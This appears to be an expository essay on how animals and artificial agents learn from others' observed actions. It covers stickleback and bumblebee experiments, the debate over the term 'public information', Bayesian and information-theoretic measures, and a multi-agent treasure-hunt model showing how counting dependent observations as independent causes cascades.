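# Learning from the observed actions of other agents: public information in animals, artificial agents and cooperative AI

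## What can be learned by watching another agent

Social learning is learning from the behaviour of others, or from what that behaviour leaves behind, rather than by trial and error alone. Animals rely on it when they choose food, nest sites and mates, and people rely on it when they pick the fuller of two restaurants. Engineers now build artificial agents that share an environment and can see one another act, so social learning also occurs in software. In each case, one agent acts for its own reasons, and another that sees it may learn something about the world. How much the observer learns depends on exactly what it sees.

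In an experiment described in *A four-questions perspective on public information use in sticklebacks (Gasterosteidae)*, Webster, Chouinard-Thuly and colleagues (2019) kept a single stickleback in a clear holding unit in the middle of a tank. Behind transparent walls at each end, three other sticklebacks ate pieces of bloodworm sinking through a feeder. The feeder had a clear front and opaque sides, so the fish in the middle could watch the others lunge and eat but could not see the food. The end chambers were watertight, so it could not smell the food either. One feeder delivered food three times as fast as the other. After six minutes, the experimenters slid black screens across both ends, waited a minute and let the fish swim where it liked. Nine-spined sticklebacks tend to head for the end where food was delivered faster.

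The fish in the middle is the *observer*, the agent that watches and may learn. The fish at the ends are *demonstrators*, a word that biologists use whether or not the animal means to show anything. If the observer had swum over and searched for food itself, it would have gained *personal information*, which an agent learns from its own dealings with the environment. Instead, it had only *social information*, which comes from the behaviour of others. The demonstrators lunged because they were hungry, so their lunges were *cues*, which inform others without that being their purpose. A *signal*, such as an alarm call, is behaviour or a trait that evolved, or was designed, to inform others. Economists, however, use "private signal" to mean a piece of evidence that one agent has and others cannot see directly. *Private evidence* is a less confusing name for it.

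### The classification of 2004

Much of this vocabulary took its present form in *Public information: from nosy neighbors to cultural evolution*, a 2004 review in *Science* by Étienne Danchin, Luc-Alain Giraldeau, Thomas Valone and Richard Wagner. They classified information first by its source and then by its content. An animal's information is either personal or social, and social information comes from either signals or cues. They called information from cues "inadvertent social information". Some cues show only where a resource is. Others show how good it is, because the observer can see how well the demonstrators are doing, and they kept the term *public information* for information from these cues.

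Feeding sites illustrate the last division. Duboscq, Romano and colleagues (2016), in *Social Information Transmission in Animals*, write that an animal's choice of site can depend on whether others are already feeding there, or on how they feed, which may indicate the quality of the food. A bird that sees a flock on a field learns that there is probably food there, but it has to see how often the others find food to learn whether the field is worth the flight. Coolen and colleagues (2005) cite Dall and others, who refine the distinction by treating location cues as discrete information (the food is there or it is not) and public information as graded.

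Valone had introduced the term "public information" in 1989 for the narrower problem of when a forager should give up on a patch of hidden food. According to Valone (1990), in *Information and exploitation*, a solitary forager can use what it has found in the patch so far and what it knows from experience about how food is distributed in the environment. A forager in a group can also watch how its companions fare. Their failures are as useful as their successes, and Valone and Benkman (1999), in *Public information as a mechanism favouring social aggregation*, explicitly count the unsuccessful search time of others as public information. If each bird in a group of N sees every probe and gives a companion's empty probe the same weight as its own, the group gathers evidence N times as fast as a single bird and should abandon an empty patch N times sooner.

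Valone and Benkman also distinguish public information from local enhancement, the much older idea that animals find food by going where others are. Researchers can easily see one animal join another, but they have to infer a change in an animal's estimate of a patch from evidence such as when it leaves.

### Why cues should be reliable, and what watching does to the watched

Danchin and his co-authors expected inadvertent cues to be trustworthy because natural selection acts on a feeding fish according to how well it feeds. A fish that lunged at nothing to fool a neighbour would waste effort it could have spent eating. A signal, however, exists to produce a reaction in the receiver, so selection can favour a misleading one when the sender benefits from the receiver's mistake. Receivers adjust to this. Duboscq and colleagues report that yellow-bellied marmots spend more time being vigilant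 after an alarm call from a caller they judge unreliable, which means they go back to collecting personal information.

The argument supports inferring the demonstrator's success from its lunge, but not inferring the observer's prospects from that success. This is presumably why the 2004 definition refers to the performance of individuals with similar environmental requirements. Valone and Benkman mention two ways the second inference can fail. Members of a flock may differ in foraging ability, for instance because their bills differ in size, and a large patch may be rich in one part and bare in another. A bird that relies on a companion's success may therefore go hungry even though the companion has not deceived it.

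Reliability also depends on how being watched affects the demonstrator. It can harm the demonstrator, as when scrub jays learn where other jays have stored food and steal it. It can make no difference, as when a flycatcher settles in a wood where others raised many young and there are nest sites to spare. It can also benefit the demonstrator. Cleaner fish feed on the bodies of larger "client" fish, and clients that have watched a cleaner cooperate with others spend more time near it, so a cleaner that cooperates while being watched can attract more clients.

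These differences matter because the argument from selection assumes that observers have a negligible effect on the demonstrator. Selection can favour demonstrators that conceal what they have found if observers harm them, or that exaggerate the informative part of their behaviour if observers help them. Through such exaggeration, a cue can gradually become a signal. Danchin and his co-authors acknowledged that signals may evolve from cues. Their expectation that cues are reliable is best treated as a starting point, and it is strongest for demonstrators that observers neither help nor harm.

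### The dispute over the concept

In April 2005, *Science* printed four letters about the review, with a reply. In *Defining the Concept of Public Information*, Lotem and Winkler (2005) accepted the evidence that animals use what others do, but objected that the concept was vague. They wrote that the review had used "public information" for a type of information, a phenomenon and a research tool, so readers could not tell whether it meant a theory, a process or a potential resource. They preferred the plain meaning, a potential resource, because it leaves two clear questions for research: how much animals use it, and how much they pass it on across generations.

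Lotem and Winkler also thought that the definition of public information drew its boundaries in the wrong place. Location and quality often go together in nature. A male's position on a lek (a display ground where males gather and females choose mates) may be a good guide to his quality, and an observer has no reason to separate the two. Birdsong evolved as a signal, but it also reveals how many males live nearby. Excluding signals would also exclude teaching, the most advanced way in which animals and people pass on what they know. Lotem and Winkler proposed that public information should include any information derived from the behaviour of others.

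In a separate letter, Bednekoff accepted the narrow definition but complained that the review's own examples did not fit it. A jay that robs a cache needs to know only where the cache is, and a fish that avoids water containing alarm substance need not have observed any behaviour. He thought "social information" would have done just as well in many passages.

In their reply, Danchin and his co-authors defended the narrow term by its long use in the literature, and pointed out that they had coined "inadvertent social information" for readers who wanted a broader one. They had left out signals and teaching on purpose, to study what follows from inadvertent information alone. They also declined to call information a resource, because using it does not usually deplete it. They partly accepted an objection from a third critic, Dall. The review had defined information as "anything that reduces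 uncertainty", and Dall observed that when a predator kills an animal, uncertainty about the animal's future falls sharply although the animal has learned nothing. In response, they added that the reduction must potentially allow a more adaptive response.

This reply answers the complaint about teaching, since anyone may define a term so as to study one thing at a time, but it does not address the point about leks. Location and quality do come mixed in the wild, though an experimenter can separate them. In the stickleback tank, there are three fish at each end, so the presence of others favours neither side and only the rate of feeding differs. The distinction therefore still holds between the inferences an observer might draw, but finding out which one the animal is drawing requires a controlled comparison.

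"Public information" means one thing in game theory and economics and another in ecology. Game theorists and economists use "public" in roughly its ordinary sense of available to all, so public information is information that every player has, such as a posted price or a card lying face up on the table. Stricter models add that every player knows that the others have it too. Private information is information that only some players have. Ecologists define public information by its content, which is how well another animal has done. If a single stickleback, unnoticed, sees another one feeding well, it has public information in the ecologists' sense and private information in the game theorists'. A posted price is public in the game theorists' sense but need not be in the ecologists', because it may not reveal how well anyone has done.

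### Observed choices and observed outcomes

Biologists who study mate choice have had particular difficulty with the term. In many species a female becomes more likely to choose a male after she has seen another female choose him. Witte, Kniel and Kureck (2015), in *Mate-choice copying*, adopt a definition by Pruett-Jones that compares probabilities. Let P(m) be the probability that a female chooses male m when nothing is known about his history. There is copying if

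P(m | another female mated with m) > P(m) > P(m | another female avoided m).

Witte and colleagues add the condition that the observer must be responding to the sexual interaction itself and not to its consequence, such as eggs in a nest. This separates copying from responses to such consequences, but it also rules out a visible result, which is what made the feeding sticklebacks informative. The observing female knows that another female chose this male, but nobody knows yet how the choice will turn out. Even so, Witte and colleagues write of copiers that gather public information about potential mates.

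One can defend the usage by treating the male, rather than the other female, as the demonstrator. Mating is then his success, so the observer has seen a performance of sorts and not only another female's decision. This defence works for some purposes, since a male that courts well may father sons that court well. But it doesn't help with the question the observing female presumably faces, which is whether females benefit from choosing this male.

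Naming the two things separately is clearer than arguing over the label. An *observed choice* is what another agent chose, seen without its outcome. An *observed outcome* is how well the choice went for that agent. Bumblebees use observed choices when they go to flowers of the colour on which they saw other bees. Flycatchers use observed outcomes when they pick a breeding habitat by the number or condition of the young that others raised there. Duboscq and colleagues correctly list both as cases of social transmission, but the two observers have learned different things.

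An outcome is direct evidence about the option. To use it, the observer need not know what the demonstrator believed, only that its own needs are similar. A choice is indirect evidence, because it depends on the demonstrator's private evidence and preferences. To infer the option's quality from the choice, the observer has to make assumptions about both. The demonstrator may have had poor evidence, wanted something else, or copied a third party, and the observer cannot tell from the choice alone whether any of these is true.

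An animal's choice can sometimes tell an observer more than the outcome of that choice. A single outcome can be due to luck, and outcomes come late. For example, young birds fledge at the end of the season, when it is too late to choose again. A choice is visible at once, and if a female inspected a dozen males before choosing a mate, her choice may reflect more evidence than the observer could gather in a week.

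The weakness of choices as evidence compounds in groups. *Herding* occurs when agents' choices converge because they respond to one another's choices. It can end in an *information cascade*, in which choices no longer depend on private evidence, so later observers learn nothing new from them. In their 2005 reply, Danchin and his co-authors describe cascades as public information overriding personal information, which departs from their own narrow definition of public information, because animals in a cascade follow the decisions of others.

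### When the agents are artificial

In computer science, a *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action. "Swim to the end where the lunges came faster" is a policy, and so is the program that steers a warehouse robot. *Reinforcement learning* is a way to obtain a policy without writing it by hand. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward over time. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents this way in a shared environment, where each agent's reward may depend on what the others do.

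A *language-model agent* is a large language model whose output leads to actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. The model has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. The agent may work alone or among other agents. *Cooperative AI* is research on how AI systems can find and keep to jointly beneficial behaviour with other agents and with people.

| | Stickleback | Agent in multi-agent reinforcement learning | Language-model agent |
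|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | A fish at the feeder | Another agent in the same simulated world, whether an expert, a fellow learner or a fixed script | Another agent at work on the same files, market or task |
| Cue | Lunges at food | Movements, and changes to the world, that reach the observer's inputs | Commands, edits, purchases or votes that the observer can read |
| Outcome | Food eaten | Reward, or a visible trace of it such as a fruit that vanishes | A passed test, an error message, a profit or loss |
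| Personal information | Its own search for food | Its own observations and rewards | The results of its own actions |

Observers differ in how easily they can get the information in the outcome row. The stickleback can see its neighbours eat. In reinforcement learning, reward is a number inside the training program, and an observing agent normally cannot access a demonstrator's reward unless a designer supplies it. Without that number or some visible trace of the outcome in the environment, the observer can learn only from the demonstrator's choices. A language-model agent is in a similar position when it can read another agent's answer but cannot see whether the answer was right. For artificial agents, then, whether an observer sees outcomes or only choices is partly a design decision.

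The argument that cues are reliable also applies to artificial agents, with training in place of natural selection, and it has the same limit. If an agent is rewarded only for its own task, and observers' behavior does not affect that reward, training does not favor misleading them. If its reward also rises when a teammate responds well to its actions, training can shape its movements into signals. If its reward rises when a rival makes a mistake, training can teach it to mislead.

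The actions of language-model agents are harder to classify as cues or signals because these agents use text both to do their work and to communicate, and one line in a shared log may do both. An edit to a file is usually a cue, and a note to colleagues about the edit is a signal, but an agent that knows who reads the file may write the edit with those readers in mind.

Artificial agents also act for people, so being watched carries a risk that the fish do not face. *Information leakage* is the disclosure of an agent's private evidence, its goals or its user's data through its observable behaviour. If an agent books flights for a company during secret merger talks, a competitor that can see the bookings may work out the merger from the destinations, even if the agent never sends a message about it.

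## How animals judge quality from others' success

To test whether an animal judges how good a feeding place is, and not just whether it has food, an experimenter has to put food in two places and make the demonstrators do better at one. Coolen, van Bergen and colleagues (2003), in *Species difference in adaptive use of public information in sticklebacks*, ran this test on nine-spined sticklebacks (*Pungitius pungitius*) and three-spined sticklebacks (*Gasterosteus aculeatus*). Both species went to places where they had earlier seen others find food, but only the nine-spined sticklebacks used the others' success to pick the richer of two places. They did so with demonstrators of either species.

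This result is odd because the two species share fresh and coastal waters across much of the northern hemisphere, often shoal together and have similar life histories. Webster and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments to explain the difference.

### What each step of the test rules out

A fish might swim to the richer end of its tank for reasons unrelated to judging quality, and most details of the procedure are designed to rule out one of these reasons.

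The groups are the same size, so the observer cannot be choosing the larger shoal. The food is hidden and the end chambers are watertight, so the observer cannot see or smell the food. All the fish in a trial are within 3 millimetres of one another in length, in case the observer prefers larger fish. The experimenters pick the rich side at random for each trial, in case the observer prefers one side.

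All the fish have gone without food for a day. At the start of the first, third and fifth minutes, the experimenter uses a pipette to put two small pieces of bloodworm into the rich feeder. The poor feeder gets plain tank water the first two times and bloodworm only in the fifth minute. The water is therefore disturbed equally often at both ends, so the observer cannot use that to choose between them. Because both groups eat in the fifth minute, the observer also cannot choose by whether fish found food at an end or by where it last saw fish feeding. If the demonstrators leave any food, the experimenters abandon the trial.

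The experimenters then put in the screens so that the observer can no longer see the other fish feeding. Otherwise, a hungry observer might simply join them, which takes no memory. The observer then has five minutes to choose, while the experimenters note its position every six seconds. The main score is the time it spends within 8 centimetres of the rich end minus the time it spends within the same distance of the poor end. The experimenters also record which of these two zones it enters first.

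Two members of the team had tested in earlier work whether fish reach the rich end only because they are already pointing that way. The direction a fish faced on release did not predict which end it visited first, and fish still found the rich end after swimming through a chicane that turned them away from it. When the experimenters swapped the landmarks beside the two feeding places, the fish went to the old location, so ninespines remember the place rather than its landmarks.

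Ninespines can put feeding rate ahead of the number of fish. After seeing two fish at one end and six at the other, without seeing any feeding, they preferred the end where the six had been. When they had also seen the two fish feeding faster than the six, they preferred the end where the two had been.

### Which species use it

Webster and colleagues ran the test on 945 sticklebacks from five genera, in six laboratories in North America, Europe and Japan. In the table, a population shows a clear preference if the whole 95% confidence interval for its mean score lies above zero.

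| Genus | Populations | Fish | Populations with a clear preference for the rich end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pungitius* (includes the ninespine) | 15 | 382 | 11 |
| *Culaea* (brook stickleback) | 6 | 104 | 2 |
| *Gasterosteus* (includes the threespine) | 16 | 420 | 0 |
| *Apeltes* (fourspine stickleback) | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| *Spinachia* (sea stickleback) | 1 | 19 | 0 |

The four *Pungitius* populations whose intervals included zero may still have the ability. With about 25 fish per population, an interval can include zero by chance even when the fish have a preference, and the time scores gave no sign that populations of the same species differed. For the same reason, a threespine population whose interval includes zero may still have a preference. The direct comparison between genera is better evidence. *Pungitius* spent more time at the rich end than *Gasterosteus* and was more likely to go there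 first (p < 0.001 for both). Webster and colleagues also analysed 14 British threespine samples separately, and one had an interval that excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce.

The evidence for public information use is weaker in *Culaea*, the closest relative of *Pungitius*. The genus differed from *Gasterosteus* on both measures, but only two of its six populations individually showed a clear preference. The *Apeltes* fish preferred the poor end, with an interval entirely below zero. They might also have been using public information, but Webster and colleagues tested 20 fish from one population and reasonably drew no firm conclusion.

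The ability is just as patchy among birds. Starlings and red crossbills have used public information in experiments, while blackbirds and budgerigars have not.

Some reports that threespines use public information rely on a looser sense of the term. *Teaching laboratory for large cohorts of undergraduates* (Borcherding, Webster and Heubel, 2019) describes a University of Cologne class in which students ran 781 trials over several years. It concludes that threespines "can make use of public/social information". But only one of the two feeding tubes in each tank held food, so the fish never had to compare two places that both had food. *Fishy culture in a changing world* (2025), a review, notes that biologists often apply "public information" to everything a fish learns from its social environment. Threespines certainly use public information in that sense, so the disagreement with Webster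 and colleagues is only about what the term means.

### Predators and upbringing

Coolen and colleagues suspected that predators explain the difference between the species. Threespines have larger spines, which make them harder for predatory fish to swallow. Ninespines are more vulnerable, so they have more to gain from learning about food without leaving cover. In the 2003 experiment, the ninespines did prefer to watch from vegetation, where they could see both groups at once, and the threespines did not.

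If ninespines use public information to avoid danger, and if the habit adjusts to local conditions, it should be stronger where there are more predators. Webster and colleagues tested this in 180 ninespines from nine British streams and other channels, five of them with major predatory fish, and in 280 threespines from 14 channels, nine of them with such predators. They found no effect in either species. Their measure of danger was rough, since it left out birds, insects and the number of predatory fish. The comparison also provides little evidence about the distant past, because if the ability arose in a common ancestor of *Pungitius* and *Culaea* and has stayed much the same since, it would not vary with today's predators.

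A comparison within the threespine species counts more strongly against the predation hypothesis, although it concerns a simpler ability. Some lakes in British Columbia hold two forms of threespine that have diverged since the last ice age. Benthic fish forage near the shore among dense plants and are fairly solitary. Limnetic fish feed in shoals in open water, and their longer spines and heavier armour suggest that they face more predators as adults. Keagy, Lehto and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated parallel differentiation of social learning differences in benthic and limnetic threespine*, let both forms watch one group getting bloodworms and another getting only water. After the demonstrators had gone, the benthic fish from two lakes were more likely than the limnetic fish to go first to the side where they had seen feeding (p = 0.02), which is the opposite of what the predation hypothesis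 predicts. The limnetic fish also took longer to start moving, which suggests that they were more cautious.

Keagy and colleagues propose that limnetic fish depend so heavily on staying with the shoal that heading for a place the others have left does them more harm than good. This is plausible, but it was one of the hypotheses they set out to compare, and the samples were small because the fish are endangered. Only 73 fish made a choice, and these included fish from a third lake, where the two forms have interbred and the pattern seemed to reverse. The study also doesn't concern public information in the narrow sense, because one side had no food. Still, it shows that closely related fish can quickly come to differ in how they use what others do.

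Upbringing is another possible explanation. Webster and colleagues caught young ninespines less than 9 millimetres long in an English brook and raised them for five months. In one experiment, they fed half the tanks at the same time and place every day and varied the time and place for the other half. In a second experiment, they raised some fish alone and others in groups of four. All four sets of fish then preferred the rich end, with no detectable difference between the feeding schedules (p = 0.58) or between fish raised alone and in groups (p = 0.81).

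These results are weaker than they look, because the fish were already swimming and feeding for themselves when the experimenters caught them. By then they may have learned that other fish feeding means food. Months alone would keep a fish from learning this only if it had not learned it already. Only 15 of the fish raised alone survived to take the test, too few to reveal a modest effect. Some of the 945 fish in the survey hatched in the laboratory and did no worse than wild-caught fish, but they lived in groups, so they had presumably watched one another eat.

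Adult ninespines also change how much they use public information. According to *Reproductive state affects reliance on public information in sticklebacks*, females carrying eggs rely on it more than non-breeding fish do, and breeding males stop using it. Ninespines also rely on it more when their personal information is out of date. A fish that fails the test may therefore have the ability but not be using it. Webster and colleagues tested only non-breeding fish, which removes differences in breeding state as an explanation, but their results do not show whether threespines are unable to use public information or just did not use it in the test tank.

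### What the observer responds to

Since the observer cannot see the food, it must be judging by something the demonstrators do. Webster and colleagues first found that demonstrators given more food swim more and strike at the food more often, and that ninespines also stay closer to the feeder and to one another. The experimenters then reproduced each difference without giving any food. To make one group more active, they kept it in water at 18°C and the other group at 8°C. To make one group strike more, they shone a red laser dot into its feeder three times and into the other group's feeder once, because sticklebacks attack red spots. They used transparent barriers to control how close the fish were to one another and to the feeder.

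Sticklebacks of both species approached the more active group, and the group that struck more, as long as they could see it. Distance and spacing had no effect. Once the demonstrators were gone, only the ninespines still preferred the end where that group had been. So threespines notice and immediately respond to these cues, but do not use them later to choose a place.

The laser experiment also shows how a ninespine can misjudge a food patch. The demonstrators were attacking a spot of light and ate nothing, yet the observers preferred the end with more strikes. They were responding to the strikes, which usually accompany eating in a stream. This rule works well as long as fish rarely strike when there is no food.

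When one group was more active and the other struck more often, neither species showed a preference. The experimenters then used computer-animated ninespines to vary one behaviour while holding the rest constant. Real ninespines preferred the side where the animated fish struck more often or showed all the signs of good feeding at once, but higher swimming speed alone had no effect. Webster and colleagues suggest that the animation left out subtler features of active fish, such as posture and sudden acceleration.

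The animation also helps with a gap in the ordinary test. With live demonstrators, the rich group always eats first, so a fish that returned to wherever it first saw feeding would pass. In the animated version, both groups made their first strikes at 90 seconds and their last at 540, and the rich group made four more rounds of strikes in between. To pass, an observer had to respond to how often the animated fish struck, not when they began. The result was borderline (p = 0.05, from 14 fish), so the test is worth repeating with more fish.

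### Judging a rival

Sticklebacks in these experiments use the demonstrators' success to judge a place, but other fish use it to judge the demonstrators themselves. In *From fish to fashion*, a review of social learning, Laland, Atton and Webster (2011) describe experiments in which male green swordtails watched other males fight. The watchers were less likely to start or escalate fights with the males they had seen win, and less likely to beat them. Male Siamese fighting fish also use what they see of their neighbours' fights when they later meet those neighbours. By watching, a bystander can learn which rivals are dangerous without risking injury.

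To learn from a fight, an observer needs to know how its own strength compares with the winner's. It does not need to share the winner's tastes, as it would if it were copying a choice of food. Fights involve both cues and signals. A threat display is a signal to the opponent, and a bystander that learns from it is eavesdropping, so such cases fall partly outside the narrow definition of public information.

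After watching a series of fights, the cichlid *Astatotilapia burtoni* seems able to rank its rivals as well as remember who won, and the ranking affects which of them it fights. Ranking them requires combining separate observations. If A beats B and B beats C, then A probably outranks C, even if the observer has never seen A and C together.

### Special ability or ordinary learning?

Webster and colleagues tested whether ninespines are better learners in general than threespines. They used four tasks, and 20 fish of each species attempted each task ten times. One was the public-information test, and another was the same test with the demonstrators still visible. In the other two, the fish had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze held food, either from its side or from the colour of its wall. The ninespines did better than the threespines only on the public-information test. Webster and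 colleagues concluded that the ability to use public information is an "ecological specialization", and that it seems mechanistically distinct from other forms of learning.

The rival explanation is *associative learning*, the ordinary process by which an animal comes to treat one thing as a sign of another. The psychologists Heyes and Pearce have suggested how this could work in sticklebacks. A fish that has eaten in company may learn to associate the sight of others feeding with food for itself. That sight then becomes attractive, and so does any place where the fish sees it. Psychologists call this second step *second-order conditioning*. Pavlov's dogs, for example, first learned that the sound of a metronome meant food, and then that a black square went with the metronome. They then salivated at the square, although it had never come with food.

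A process of this kind can favour the richer of two places without any estimate of quality. In the simplest textbook rule, each pairing closes a fixed fraction *a* of the gap between the current strength of an association, *V*, and its maximum, *λ*. Starting from zero, the strength after *n* pairings is

V = λ(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

If *a* is 0.2, one bout of feeding gives the poor end an associative strength of 0.20λ, and three bouts give the rich end 0.49λ. A fish that swims to the place with the stronger association will choose the rich end, as it will for any value of *a* between 0 and 1.

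Bumblebees provide the cleanest evidence that animals can copy in this way. Dawson, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Observation Emerges from Simple Associations in an Insect Model*, controlled what each observer had already learned about other bees. Scientific American's *Does Social Learning Need to be Social?* describes the three groups. The first learned that feeders with other bees on them held sugar water. The second learned that feeders with bees held bitter quinine and those without bees held sugar. The third visited both kinds of feeder but never found other bees there. All three then watched bees on flowers of one colour and chose between that colour and another. The first group chose the colour they had seen bees on, and the second group avoided it. The third group tried each colour equally, as Pappas reports in *Surprisingly Simple Logic Explains Amazing Bee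 Abilities*.

The second group matters most because bad experiences might weaken a built-in rule to copy other bees, but it is hard to see why they would turn it into avoidance. Ordinary association predicts avoidance. Avarguès-Weber and Chittka (2014), in *Observational Conditioning in Flower Choice Copying by Bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)*, explain why one association is not enough. In some experiments, the observer watches through a screen, so it gets no reward while it watches, and no other bees are present when it chooses. The value it places on other bees must have passed to the flower.

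The bee result doesn't settle the matter for sticklebacks, because the bees saw only which flowers others chose and did not have to compare how well two groups were doing. Webster and Laland (2018) provide closer evidence from both stickleback species. They tested whether experience affects how fish respond to cues that there is food at the water surface. Fish of both species responded only if they had found food this way themselves and had also seen others do so, as an associative account would predict.

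However, association alone does not explain why threespines fail the public-information test. They notice the feeding cues and learned about as well as ninespines in the mazes. In the ten-trial test, the experimenters put bloodworms at the rich end after each choice and gave the fish 15 minutes to eat them, so threespines had repeated chances to learn that the busier end had food. They still went there first less often than ninespines did.

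But this does not show that ninespines learn by a different process from threespines. The two species performed similarly in the mazes, which is evidence against a general difference in learning ability. Ninespines may pay closer attention to distant feeding, or find it more attractive, and then form associations exactly as threespines do. Webster and colleagues suggest that selection may have adjusted perception, motivation or information processing rather than improved learning. Their evidence supports this much better than it supports a separate learning mechanism.

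Insect researchers have reached a similar view. Dawson's thesis, *Social Information Use in Social Insects*, concludes that bees may have special adaptations for receiving social information but learn from it through general associative mechanisms. *A social insect perspective on the evolution of social learning mechanisms* (Leadbeater and Dawson, 2017) likewise places the effects of natural selection within an associative framework. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) develops a computational theory in which genetic predispositions help make the behaviour of others important in learning. Such an animal could be called specialised in which events it learns from.

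An experiment modelled on the bee study could test this in fish. Experimenters could raise ninespines from eggs, so that they had no experience of feeding with other fish, and then let some find food only where other fish were not feeding. If those fish later avoided the busier end, association would explain the direction of their preference, and a specialisation would be needed only to explain why ninespines learn so readily from feeding cues. If they went to the busier end, that would be strong evidence against the associative account.

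## How much an observed action reveals

A nine-spined stickleback that heads for the end where it saw more strikes is using the strikes as evidence of food. How good that evidence is depends on how often fish strike when food is plentiful and how often they strike when it is scarce. An observer that knows both frequencies can use Bayes' rule to work out how far an action should change its beliefs. If w is a possible state of the world and a is the action, then

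P(w | a) = P(a | w) P(w) / P(a).

Suppose a demonstrator can go left or right, one side is better, and the observer starts out thinking that each side is equally likely to be the better one. It knows from experience that the demonstrator goes left 80% of the time if left is better and 30% of the time if it is not. It now sees the demonstrator go left. The probability that left is better rises to

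(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

How much the observer learns from a move to the left depends on the ratio of 80 to 30. If the demonstrator went left 80% of the time whichever side was better, the observer would learn nothing from seeing it go left. This demonstrator goes left slightly more often than right overall, so a move to the right would be stronger evidence, and would cut the probability that left is better to 22%.

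The calculation assumes that the two agents want the same thing. Suppose instead that the observer thinks the demonstrator is equally likely to want the opposite. A demonstrator with opposite tastes goes left 30% of the time when left is better for the observer and 80% of the time when right is better. Averaged over both kinds of demonstrator, the chance of going left is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, whichever side is better for the observer. Seeing the demonstrator go left therefore leaves the observer's belief that left is better at 50%.

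An observer can learn from a demonstrator with opposite preferences if it knows they are opposite. Mann (2020), in *Collective decision-making by rational agents with differing preferences*, writes that the choices of others are useful only if those others have similar preferences, which is a fair rule of thumb but slightly too strong. If the observer were certain that the demonstrator wanted the opposite, seeing it move left would lower the observer's probability for left from 50% to 27%, as large a shift as the original one. The observer learned nothing in the mixed case because it did not know which kind of demonstrator it was watching.

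### Relevant and digested information

Information theory puts a number on this. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

In the left-right example, the demonstrator's move gives the observer about 0.19 bits of information about which side is better if the observer knows that they share tastes, and zero bits if their tastes are equally likely to match or differ. A demonstrator that always chose the better side would provide one full bit.

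Most of what an agent could learn about its surroundings makes no difference to what it should do. A forager choosing between two valleys could memorise every tree in both, but one bit is enough for the decision. *Relevant information* is the least information an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Let R be the state of the environment and A the agent's action, and let a strategy specify how likely each action is in each state. Then

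RI(u) = the minimum of I(A; R) over all strategies with an average payoff of at least u.

Mutual information is symmetric, so RI(u) is also the least information about the environment that an agent performing at level u can reveal to someone who sees everything it does.

Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, build on an argument they first made in 2011. Agents with similar goals and bodies need similar relevant information, and they have to act on that information to benefit from it, so their actions contain it. Because there are usually far fewer possible actions than possible states of the environment, the information relevant to a decision is likely to be more concentrated in another agent's actions than in the environment. Salge and Polani call this *digested information* because the observed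 agent has already separated what matters from what does not.

The argument gives an agent a reason to watch others even if nobody is trying to communicate. But it depends on the agents having similar goals, and their actions are only likely to concentrate useful information. In Salge and Polani's model, an agent learns much more by observing the environment directly than by watching others.

### A treasure hunt with ten locations

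One of ten locations holds treasure. On each turn, an agent visits the location it thinks most likely, choosing at random among ties, and finds out whether the treasure is there. It crosses off empty locations, so a lone agent needs 5.5 turns on average to find the treasure, a success rate of 0.18 per turn. When an agent finds the treasure, a newcomer that doesn't know where it is takes the agent's place. The treasure stays where it is, so the agents never compete for it.

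In this case, an agent sees where another agent goes, but not what it finds there. None of the agents it can watch knows where the treasure is, because those that find it leave. But they have ruled out some empty locations, so 18% of their visits are to the treasure's location and about 9% are to each of the others. Seeing one agent visit a location therefore raises the observer's probability that the treasure is there from 10% to 18%. On average, one observed action provides about 0.042 bits of information about the treasure's location.

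Inspecting a location gives an agent about 0.468 bits, eleven times as much as watching another agent act, because one inspection in ten removes all uncertainty. But in this model an agent can watch the nine others without giving up any of its own search. When Salge and Polani let one agent watch the rest, its success rose to 0.30 per turn.

When all ten agents watched one another, success rose to 0.99. The agents try one location after another until one of them finds the treasure. Before its first turn, the newcomer that replaces the finder sees where the others go, so it goes there too. The agents' actions preserve the knowledge even after every agent that had it has been replaced.

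Salge and Polani then let the treasure move. On each turn, it had a 1% chance of jumping to a random location. A lone agent that ignored this eventually crossed off all ten locations and fell back on random search, and its success dropped below 0.15. The remedy is to allow for the move. After each turn, the agent adjusts its probability for every location t:

P′(t) = 0.01 × 1/10 + 0.99 × P(t).

An empty location now gets a probability of 0.001 instead of zero, and the locations the agent checked longest ago become the most likely. This change brought the lone agent back to 0.18.

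Watching others and allowing for the move had each helped, but when Salge and Polani combined them, success fell to 0.10, no better than chance. All ten agents kept visiting the same location and found treasure only when it happened to land there.

In the model, each agent treats every visit it sees as new evidence from an independent searcher. Such a searcher is about twice as likely to be at the treasure as at any other given place, so each sighting roughly doubles that location's weight relative to the others. If an agent has just found location 3 empty and then sees the other nine agents go there, its weight for location 3 starts at 0.001 and nearly doubles nine times, reaching about 0.46. Each of the remaining locations has a weight of about 0.11 if the agent has no other evidence, so the agent returns to the place it has just found empty. This could not happen while the agents believed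 that the treasure never moved, because a location found empty then had a weight of zero, which no number of sightings could raise.

The mistake is to count dependent actions as independent evidence. The nine went to location 3 largely because they had seen one another go there, so nine visits may provide little more evidence than one. Salge and Polani knew their update rule had this flaw. They kept it because an exact rule would require each agent to remember all its past interactions and know how every source of information affects the others. Agents that reason correctly can also end up in a cascade, but for a different reason.

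Salge and Polani solved the problem by limiting how much agents saw. Each agent had a fixed chance of seeing any given action. Success rose from 0.18 with no observation to about 0.32 when agents saw 30% of the others' actions, but fell back to about 0.10 from 50% upwards. At 30%, an agent sees about three of the nine visits per turn. Three sightings raise the weight on an empty location only from 0.001 to about 0.008, so the agent's own inspection still matters.

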